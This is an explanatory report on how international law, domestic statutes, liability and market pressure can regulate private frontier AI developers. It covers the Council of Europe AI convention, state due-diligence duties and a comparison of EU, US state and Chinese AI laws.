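# Indirect regulation of private AI developers through states, consumers and investors

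## What does it mean to regulate an AI developer indirectly?

Indirect regulation means influencing a company through someone else, such as a government, a customer, an investor or an insurer, or through the costs it faces, without giving it an order. Most industries have some of it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an old example, fire safety in American buildings. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. This private body drafts model safety codes that have no legal force of their own, but state and local governments almost always adopt them because insurers grade each community on how rigorously it enforces the codes and set prices to match.

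Indirect regulation matters for AI because frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, are mostly private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell across borders, and a serious accident could also do harm across borders, so governments have begun to write international agreements about AI. But a treaty is an agreement among states. Companies cannot join one, so its rules have to reach them through an intermediary.

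### Why a treaty stops at the state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the basic rules for other treaties, defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Even a state is not bound by a treaty until it consents. *Article 34*, a commentary on that rule, traces it to the sovereignty and independence of states.

Many treaties regulate companies by placing obligations on states, as the legal scholar Vázquez (2005) shows in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*. The international convention against bribing foreign officials is plainly aimed at companies, but it works by obliging states to make bribery a crime. The convention against racial discrimination likewise obliges states to act against discrimination by private organisations. The Warsaw Convention of 1929, on air travel,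 makes the airline "liable" for a passenger's injuries. Vázquez reads even this as an instruction to national courts about how to decide such cases, which means that only a state can break the convention.

True exceptions are narrow and mainly cover war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour. The Nuremberg tribunals tried managers of companies implicated in Nazi atrocities but not the companies themselves, because the tribunals had jurisdiction only over natural persons. Vázquez sees no conceptual obstacle to a treaty that binds companies directly, but he expects states to resist one because an effective international enforcer would take control over compliance away from them. In August 2003, a United Nations sub-commission approved a draft set of human rights norms addressed to companies. Business groups objected, and the parent commission shelved the draft the following April.

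Whether international law binds companies directly or only through states makes a practical difference to their managers, who must advance shareholders' interests within the law. Vázquez points out that when international law reaches companies only through states, the law managers must obey is the domestic law of the places where they operate. A developer's lawyers could therefore correctly advise that an AI safety treaty requires nothing of their client until a legislature acts.

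### Two meanings of one word

People use "indirect" in two quite different senses. The first is regulation through a state, where a treaty commits the state and the state then passes a statute that binds the company. This is indirect only from the standpoint of international law, because the company has a direct duty (a legal obligation addressed to the company itself) under national law.

The other is regulation through incentives rather than commands. Taxes, subsidies and liability rules change how much unsafe conduct costs a company, while customers and investors change how much the company earns from it. The company can still carry on as before if it accepts the financial consequences.

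The European Union's AI Act regulates companies directly under EU law and is also a means of regulating them indirectly under a treaty. The Act applies in the member states without further legislation, so it puts duties directly on companies. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) approved the Framework Convention on AI on behalf of the EU. The convention is a Council of Europe treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the decision makes the Act and other EU law the exclusive means of carrying it out. An attached declaration uses the Act to apply the convention's principles to private companies that market or use AI systems in the EU, so the convention reaches these companies indirectly, through the EU.

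The company's duty does not depend on whether the treaty is in force. Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the convention's slow progress, reported that in September 2026 it was still not in force because it had only one of the five ratifications it needed, the EU's. The AI Act is law regardless. A direct duty can also exist without any treaty. In the United States, three states have enacted statutes on frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

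Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, objects that regulation through states leaves enforcement to governments with very unequal expertise and money, some of them poorer than the companies they are supposed to supervise. This weakness is a large part of the appeal of incentives. Parella (2024), in *Enforcing International Law Against Corporations*, starts from the same failure and asks how to get corporate leaders to follow international norms that may not bind them. Almost entirely outside the courts, she proposes working through the people whose goodwill companies need: consumers who boycott, employees who walk out, shareholders who file proposals, and insurers who write conditions into directors' policies.

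Parella's argument relies on existing norms. On labour rights or climate, a campaigner can point to an agreed international text and ask a company to meet it. Campaigners on frontier AI safety have much less to point to. Figueroa criticises the Framework Convention for restating familiar principles and adding no new mechanism for managing AI's risks.

### Regulator, intermediary, target

Political scientists have a compact way to describe all these arrangements. Abbott and Levi-Faur (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, an article written with Duncan Snidal, replace the usual picture of a rule-maker facing a rule-taker with three roles. A regulator (R) adopts a rule. A target (T) is the actor whose behaviour the rule is meant to change. An intermediary (I) stands between them and carries the rule's effect:

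R → I → T

Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack, whether staff on the ground, expertise, independence or legitimacy. The US Food and Drug Administration has too few inspectors to check food imports, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors who do the checking. The arrangement can also be tacit. For example, a regulator may require companies to publish information, expecting activists to read it and put pressure on them. States can be intermediaries too. Under a treaty, the states acting together are the regulator, each government is an intermediary, and the developer is the target. In practice there are more intermediaries, with an agency and perhaps an auditor between the government and the company.

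A rule can fail at every link added between the regulator and the developer. Abbott and his co-authors are particularly concerned with capture, in which one actor comes to dominate another that should be independent. The risk is acute where the target chooses and pays the intermediary. Private auditors had recently certified the Karachi factory that burned in 2012. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) raises a similar objection to letting AI developers pick their own safety auditors. He would rather require liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own capital.

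Intermediaries also have their own aims, which may not include safety. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2026) describes how the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the administration objected to the company's limits on the use of its AI. In this case, a government heavily penalized a frontier developer for being too restrictive. Anyone who hopes to make developers safer through their customers has to consider whether those customers will push for more safety or less.

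### One rule by four routes

In a hypothetical treaty, a group of states agrees that frontier developers should report every serious safety incident to a public authority within fifteen days. Incident reporting helps companies and regulators spot harms and respond to them sooner (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

A treaty can regulate a developer indirectly through a member state. The state passes a statute that names the authority and sets a penalty, and the developer then has a direct duty under national law to report. If the legislature never acts, the state breaches its obligation to its treaty partners, but a developer that doesn't report has broken no law.

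Financial incentives are one way to regulate a developer indirectly. For example, a state could leave incident reporting optional but change its liability law so that a developer that concealed an earlier incident pays triple damages after an accident. Or an insurer could charge less to developers that open their incident logs. Developers could still lawfully stay silent, but they would take a financial risk by doing so.

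Indirect regulation can work through a customer. For example, a hospital group might buy the developer's model only under a contract that requires notice of any serious incident within fifteen days. The developer accepts this obligation in exchange for the sale and owes it only to the hospital group, so the public authority may never hear of the incident. The clause's influence on the developer depends on how much the developer wants the hospital group's business.

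An investor, such as a pension fund, can ask the developer's board to adopt the fifteen-day rule as company policy, and vote against directors or sell its shares if they refuse. The fund cares about incidents mainly because they affect the value of its shares, so it may not take much interest in one that harms only third parties.

An advantage of the statute is that its compulsory reports would provide information the other three routes need, at least if the authority publishes them. A hospital cannot cancel a contract over an incident it never learns about, and an insurer cannot price one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report with contributors from universities, research institutes and companies, finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Incentives can also encourage developers to hide incidents, since a developer gains more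 from concealment when disclosure would do it more harm.

### What safety is worth to the developer

The three-role scheme describes who acts on whom. How strongly a company responds depends on costs, and a small model from the economics of accidents makes that relationship precise.

The starting point is an externality: harm that falls on people other than the company and its customers, and so is missing from its costs. Let *x* be what a developer spends on safety in a year, *p(x)* the probability of a serious accident that year, which falls as spending rises, and *H* the total harm if the accident happens. Let *s* be the share of that harm which the developer itself expects to pay for. It then chooses *x* to make this sum as small as possible:

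x + s·p(x)·H

The developer keeps spending until the last dollar reduces its own expected bill by exactly one dollar, without counting the savings to everyone else.

In an example with invented numbers, an accident would do $100 billion of harm. With no safety spending, the yearly probability of an accident is 1%, and each further $50 million divides that probability by about 2.7, so p(x) = 1%·exp(−x/$50m). The developer stops spending when the probability falls to 0.05% divided by *s*, or spends nothing if that figure exceeds 1%.

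| Share of harm borne (*s*) | Safety spending | Remaining yearly risk | Expected yearly harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $150m | 0.05% | $50m | about $200m |
| 0.1 | about $35m | 0.5% | $500m | about $535m |
| 0.05 or less | nothing | 1% | $1bn | $1bn |

A developer that bears a tenth of the harm leaves ten times as much risk as one that bears all of it. It spends $115 million less on safety, but other people's expected losses rise by far more than that. In the bottom row, even the first dollar spent on safety reduces the developer's own expected losses by less than a dollar.

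Each route changes the calculation differently. A command sets a minimum for *x*, whatever the developer would prefer. Liability raises *s*. A subsidy makes *x* cheaper. If the state paid 90% of the safety bill, a developer with *s* = 0.1 would behave like one with *s* = 1. Market pressure, from what customers buy and what investors fund, vote for or sell, increases the developer's own loss from an accident. If an accident would lose it $10 billion of business, the developer would act as though *s* were 0.1 higher. Starting from *s* = 0.1, it would double its safety spending to about $69 million and halve the risk to 0.25%.

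*s* is what the developer *expects* to pay, so it depends on the odds of getting caught. If a court would award full damages but victims can trace only one accident in ten to its source, *s* is 0.1. In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Curl and Rozenshtein, drawing on deterrence research, say that in practice certainty matters far more than severity, and that companies may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. The model also assumes that the developer pays. The usual principle in tort law is that whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should pay for it. Curl and Rozenshtein think this may well be the developer when a system fails unpredictably, and may be the user when someone misuses it on purpose.

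The model omits three things that matter for frontier AI. The first is competition, since the model has only one developer and real developers are racing each other. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that competitive pressure can lead developers to cut safety work that brings no market advantage. If every dollar spent on safety also lost a dollar of sales to a faster rival, the developer in the example would accept twice the risk at any *s* above 0.1.

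Nobody knows *p(x)*, either. Suppose the developer bears all the harm but believes that the starting risk is 0.1% when it is 1%. It will spend about $35 million and leave a true risk of 0.5%, the same result as if it knew the true risk but bore only a tenth of the harm. Making developers pay for harm does not correct an honest mistake of this kind.

The model also treats *H* as a sum of money that someone could pay. A company cannot pay more than it has, so one worth $10 billion faces an *s* of at most 0.1 here, whatever a court orders. Compensation also cannot bring back the dead, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to award it or company to pay it. For accidents like that, liability can work only by deterring the developer beforehand, and the deterrent effect stops growing once the liability exceeds everything the company owns.

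## What does international law require states to do about private developers?

Even without an AI treaty, states have duties concerning private companies under human rights treaties and customary international law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and regard as binding. A state can breach these duties if a developer's act counts as the state's own, or if the state fails in its own duty to supervise the developer.

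### When a company's act counts as the state's own

The standard rules are in the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, regards many of them as reflecting customary law. Under the Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

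The conduct of any state organ is attributable to the state, including that of ministries, courts, the army and the legislature of a province or of a state within a federation, such as California. A private company's conduct is attributable if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and it is doing so at the time, as when a security firm runs a prison. The same might be true of an AI company whose system decides visa applications for an immigration ministry. Private conduct is also attributable if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopts it. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held that the occupation became Iran's act once the authorities endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages, but it did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran.

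A frontier developer that trains a model for its own commercial purposes fits none of these descriptions. A government licence, a subsidy or a large contract does not change that, because the test for control is demanding. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The ICJ still declined to attribute the rebels' violations of the laws of war to the United States, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in question. An intrusion into a foreign network is therefore the state's act if a defence ministry instructs a developer to carry it out, but not if the developer's software agents break in during a careless test.

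### Responsibility for failing to regulate

Most claims about a private developer would therefore have to rest on something the state itself failed to do. In an early precedent from 1941, an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farmland in Washington State. The tribunal said that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause serious injury by fumes in another. In 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ said more generally that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

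The modern form of this duty is due diligence, which means taking reasonable measures against harm by private actors under the state's control. (Companies use the same term for checks on their own business.) The fullest recent account is the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on climate change. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for private companies' emissions because those emissions were not attributable to them. The Court answered that a state may be responsible for "not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private emissions under its jurisdiction. That failure is the state's own conduct, so the emissions themselves need not be attributable to the state.

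That sentence is in the Court's reasoning. The judges unanimously adopted the operative clause, which does not mention private actors but is worded broadly enough to include them. Under it, states must prevent significant environmental harm "by acting with due diligence and to use all means at their disposal", and this duty covers all activities within their jurisdiction or control.

The Court also explained that a diligent state needs laws, administrative procedures and a way of enforcing them, and must be vigilant in making them work. It must seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, assess major projects in advance, and sometimes notify and consult other states. The standard is stricter when the harm is more probable and serious, and when the state has more money and expertise. Even non-binding standards can help define what a diligent state would do.

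These requirements do not guarantee that harm will be prevented. A developer's model might, for example, disable hospitals in a neighbouring country. If the developer's home state, where it is incorporated or mainly operates, had ignored repeated warnings and had no relevant law, it has probably not been diligent. If the state had competent inspectors who checked the model and missed the fault, it may have broken no rule, even though the hospitals suffered the same harm.

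The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further three weeks before the ICJ. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, it set out in detail how states must regulate companies, including by passing laws that require companies to carry out their own due diligence. But both courts were answering questions about the climate. The customary duty the ICJ described is to prevent harm to the environment, and a failed hospital network is not obviously environmental harm. Applying the duty to AI therefore requires arguing either by analogy or from the older and vaguer rule about the use of a state's territory.

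### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, tried to close this gap in March 2025, a few months before the climate opinion. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* starts from the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They say that nobody can rule this out and that the law does not allow states to wait for proof, but they do not say that extinction is likely.

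The first legal premise of Druzin and colleagues is the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental law, but treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety have since used it. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is now a general principle covering dangerous technologies.

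The second premise is the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the regional human rights conventions all protect. This right prohibits the state from killing arbitrarily, which limits what a government may do with its own AI systems but does not bind private laboratories. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles do not create a legal obligation either. The right to life also requires the state to protect people's lives from other dangers. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this positive duty even to natural disasters, so the source of the danger need not be human. Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty would cover an AI system that had escaped human control.

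Together, the two premises imply that states must legislate before the danger is certain. The European Court expects states to have rules on the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of hazardous activities. States must also investigate deaths and prosecute those at fault. Druzin and colleagues add that developers should not escape blame on the grounds that their systems are unpredictable. Developers who go ahead knowing that they cannot predict a system's effects should bear more responsibility.

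### Is the danger foreseeable enough?

The weakest point in the argument is the status of the precautionary principle outside environmental law, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority themselves. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation outside that field. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who takes a strong view of precaution in environmental matters, thinks general international law limits the principle to those matters.

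It is also unclear whether the principle obliges states to act or only permits them to. The international lawyer James Crawford described precautionary regulation as justified when the evidence is unclear. That would protect a government that chose to restrict AI but would not compel a reluctant one to do so. However, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in a 2011 opinion on seabed mining that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

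The ICJ adopted that passage in its climate opinion, which helps the argument. But the Court's own conclusion was milder. It said that the precautionary approach, "where applicable, guides States" in working out what diligence requires. The Court could also rely on decades of agreed climate science, whereas there is no comparable agreement about extinction from AI.

Human rights law has its own foreseeability test, which used to be strict. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. A year earlier, it had ruled against people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger. Almost no claim about future AI systems would pass either test.

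Druzin and colleagues reply that the law has changed. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2019 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, whether or not anyone dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered a threat from sea-level rise that was ten to fifteen years away. The case is a weaker precedent than it appears, since the Committee found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders but not their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them.

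The European cases on dangerous activities have a similar limitation. The leading case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip, two years after an expert report had warned of that danger. A court would find it much easier to extend this reasoning to a documented AI hazard than to extinction, which is the most serious harm a claimant could allege but has the least support in existing case law. If a government's own testers report that a model can help its users attack power grids, and the government does nothing, a claimant hardly needs the precautionary principle.

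### Reasonable measures and causation

Even if the duty exists, states have a lot of freedom in how they carry it out. Human rights courts allow governments a "margin of appreciation" in choosing their methods, and Druzin and colleagues do not say what form AI regulation should take. A government that had done nothing would have difficulty defending itself, but one that required developers to publish safety frameworks could argue that it had chosen a reasonable method. The United States could cite its state legislatures' statutes on this subject, because international law attributes their acts to the country as a whole. Judges would be reluctant to rule that a country needed licensing when it had chosen transparency requirements.

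A further objection to demanding more than this is that regulation has costs too. John McGinnis, a law professor, argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential danger is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio formula calls for cost-effective measures, which means achieving a given level of safety at the lowest cost, not deciding whether that safety is worth having. They also cite Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. This is a good answer to McGinnis's policy argument, but it does less to establish a legal duty, because Sunstein was recommending how governments should regulate, not describing what international law already requires of them.

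In its climate opinion, the Court held that states have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. They need not conclude a treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts towards collective action. If a similar duty applied to AI, a government could still argue that restraint by one country is pointless while its rivals race ahead, but it could not use that argument to refuse to negotiate with them.

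A claimant can show that a state broke the law without proving that the state's failure caused any damage. Causation does matter for compensation, which requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. In some respects this should be easier to show for AI than for climate change. Every country contributes to climate change, but investigators might trace an AI accident to one model and one company.

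But that would only connect the harm to the company, and the claimant must still connect it to the missing regulation. A similar difficulty came up in the climate case. The ICJ thought that science could determine each country's share of emissions, but Judge Nolte stressed that it cannot determine the extent of wrongfulness, as Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* reports. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide, the Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the genocide, but awarded no compensation because nobody could show that the efforts Serbia should have made would have worked. A claimant harmed by AI would face the same question of whether an inspection the state never carried out would have prevented the harm.

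For the worst risks, cessation is a more valuable remedy than compensation, which is of little use. Cessation is an order that the state stop breaching its duty, which here would mean starting to regulate. It does not require proof of damage, so in principle a court could order it before an accident.

### People in other countries

Frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries, but their users are everywhere. Those countries' duty to protect the right to life therefore covers far fewer users if it extends only to people within their own borders.

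Druzin and colleagues think the duty clearly extends beyond a state's borders. They rely on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities originating in their territory. On this view, responsibility depends on control over the source of the harm. A developer's home state plainly has that control, since it can inspect the company's offices and data centres.

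Other courts have been more cautious. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected this approach in a climate case that six young Portuguese people brought against more than thirty countries. It held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them, and that controlling emissions did not give the other countries jurisdiction over everyone those emissions affected. The ICJ accepted in 2025 that human rights treaties apply when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory, but declined to say when a state is doing so, because the answer depends on each treaty.

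The customary duty to prevent cross-border harm clearly protects other countries, but it is most developed for environmental harm. The right to life covers any deadly threat, but it may not protect a foreigner. Neither, therefore, might protect an Indian patient who dies because an American model fails.

It is also not always clear which state should have acted. Figueroa, drawing on the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun, notes that a company may send data labelling to one country, test its system in a second and sell it in many more. The poorer countries among these may have a legal excuse, since the ICJ said that a state may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm if it lacks the resources to obtain and act on scientific information. That seems fair to the state, but it leaves people there dependent on regulators elsewhere.

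### The stricter rule for outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 treats private companies differently. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. As a compromise, Article VI makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state.

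In 2018, Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. The regulator feared that the satellites were too small for other operators to track. Swarm later agreed to pay $900,000. On the usual reading of Article VI, the United States would have been responsible for any breach of the treaty in the operation of those satellites, even though its regulator had refused permission for them.

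The Council of Europe's AI convention has no equivalent of Article VI. A treaty might, for example, ban the release of highly capable models without an independent safety test, and a developer might fake the results and deceive a competent inspector. Under due diligence, the developer's home state could defend itself by showing that its checks were reasonable. Under a clause like Article VI, the release itself would put the state in breach, however reasonable its checks were. The state would also have to approve such projects in advance and keep watching them, so it could no longer leave the field unregulated.

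An Article VI for AI would still need substantive rules for developers to follow. If a treaty contained only broad commitments to human dignity and transparency, a state would be strictly responsible for very little. In space law, the duty to pay compensation comes separately, from Article VII and a 1972 convention. A launching state must pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault, which gives governments a financial reason to be careful about what they license.

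AI development would also be harder to supervise than rocket launches. Rockets leave from a small number of known sites where other countries can see them, while a training run looks much like other work in a data centre. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no state can continuously supervise every copy. The duty would probably have to apply mainly before release, when a regulator can still find the model and stop its release.

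### Who could bring a claim?

Only states can bring cases before the ICJ, and only against states that have consented. A state can consent through a special agreement, a treaty clause or a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and China does not have one. A country harmed by an American or Chinese developer would therefore need either a relevant treaty with a disputes clause or the US or Chinese government's consent to that particular case. The Trail Smelter claim also went to arbitration only because Canada and the United States both agreed.

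A state might not have to be a victim to bring a claim. In the climate opinion, the Court said that states owe their duties to protect the climate system to the international community as a whole, so any state may demand that another stop a breach, though it cannot claim compensation for itself. The Court reasoned that all states share an interest in commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. It is an open question whether they share a similar interest in preventing an AI catastrophe. Even a state entitled to sue would still need the other state's consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

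Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights bodies because these already exist and can hear complaints from individuals. But these bodies, too, mostly cannot hear such complaints against the most important countries. The United States has ratified the Covenant, but it has ratified neither the protocol that allows individual complaints under it nor the American Convention on Human Rights. China has not ratified the Covenant. The European Court can hear complaints against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, and against France, where Mistral is based. But applicants must usually exhaust the national courts first and show that the state's failure affects them personally. In its 2024 climate judgment against Switzerland, the European Court accepted the claim of an association of older women but rejected those of four of its members.

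An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice does not require the consent of the states concerned. The General Assembly can request one by a vote, and no single country can veto it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Implications from the ICJ's Climate Opinion for Sovereigns and Businesses* says these opinions are not binding but carry substantial persuasive authority and can shape national regulation. The Assembly could ask what states must do about private AI developers, and the answer might settle whether precaution applies to AI and whether the duty protects people abroad. The Assembly requested the climate opinion in March 2023 and received it in July 2025. At that pace, a request made in December 2026 would be answered in spring 2029.

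## How does an international commitment become a duty on a company?

General international law leaves each state to decide how to supervise its AI developers. A treaty can be more specific, but it still depends on domestic implementation, which is the national laws, authorities and penalties a state uses to carry out an international commitment.

In the standard sequence, a government signs a treaty and the state later ratifies it, which makes the treaty binding on the state once it is in force. The legislature then passes a statute and puts a competent authority, usually an agency, in charge of applying it. The authority monitors companies and penalises those that break the rules. The commitment can lose some or all of its content at any of these steps.

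### Signature and ratification

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

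Under the general law of treaties, a state that signs a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it doesn't have to pass any laws. The United States signed in the last months of the Biden administration, and ratification there usually requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

Even willing governments take time to ratify the convention after signing it. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 but still had to carry out a pre-ratification analysis and align its national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The EU needed the consent of the European Parliament, which approved it by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU took 20 months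 to ratify after signing, even though it had adopted the AI Act, the law it would use to carry out the convention, before signing.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. At least three months must then pass before the convention enters into force. Even if four more signatories had ratified it in December 2026, the earliest possible date would have been April 2027.

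### What parties promise to do about companies

Article 3 of the convention requires states to apply it to work that companies do on behalf of a public authority, such as running a benefits system under contract. For all other private activity, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

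Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces this treatment of public and private actors to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The treatment gives reluctant governments considerable discretion. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that the obligation to address private risks is binding but "does not necessarily require additional legislation". A party may use administrative or voluntary measures instead. More generally, governments can carry out the convention through existing laws, official guidance or agreements with industry. A government might therefore cite a voluntary pledge, such as the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, as one of its "appropriate measures".

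Three signatories had made declarations by October 2026:

- The EU, as already described, will use the AI Act to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies.
- Norway will also apply them to private companies, but its one-sentence declaration does not name a law.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not describe.

An AI company can look up its duties under the AI Act, but it can't tell from Ukraine's declaration whether Ukraine will require anything of it. The other 18 signatories don't have to choose until they ratify.

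Even if a party applies the obligations to companies, it must still work out what companies have to do, because the obligations are broad. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, accountability and privacy. Article 16, the most relevant to frontier developers, requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including testing before first use "where appropriate". A legislature would have to decide which models need testing, who should test them and what result should stop a release, because Article 16 does not specify these.

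The convention also excludes some of the most important frontier activity. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Explanatory Report adds that once a developer releases a system, it should in principle comply, including in its design and development. But that is too late to prevent an accident during training. It is also unclear whether a model has been "made available" if only the developer's own employees use it, as may happen for months before a public release.

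Article 33 also lets a federal government reserve the right to take on obligations only as far as its constitutional division of powers allows. Where a matter belongs to its constituent states, it must inform them of the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified with this reservation, it could comply on such matters by recommending that states such as California and Texas act.

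### Authority, monitoring and penalty

Each party must set up or designate an oversight mechanism that is independent and has "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". This could be a strong requirement, since many governments would struggle to hire people who can evaluate a frontier model. But the convention does not list the powers, so one party might let its authority enter data centres and test unreleased models, while another might only let it write to developers.

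A Conference of the Parties, made up of member governments, is above the national authorities. Each government reports to it within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The Conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but the convention gives it no inspectors. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. The convention provides no compulsory court, no prescribed fine for companies and no sanction for a government that does too little.

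Suppose a party declares "other appropriate measures", publishes voluntary guidance on testing, and assigns oversight to its data protection agency without giving it new staff. A developer then releases a model without following the guidance. Other governments could complain at the Conference that the party's measures are inadequate and its agency too weak, and they might be right. But the developer has broken no law, because the party signed and ratified the commitment and named an authority without imposing a duty on the company.

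### The duties that already exist

Most binding duties on frontier developers come from legislatures that acted without a treaty. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, before anyone had signed the convention. California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) are the three American states with laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks. China began regulating generative AI in 2023.

The table compares the rules of the EU, California, New York and China. The American and European laws identify the most capable models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, a rough measure of a model's scale.

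| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that place such models on the EU market, with extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk (above 10²⁵ operations) | Technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data; for systemic-risk models, also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
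| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with an oversight office in the financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
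| China, Interim Measures on generative AI services | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Rules on content and training data; security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law | 15 August 2023 |

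The EU has the strongest enforcement powers of the three Western jurisdictions. For the first year, developers had duties but the Commission could not fine them. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, including one based abroad.

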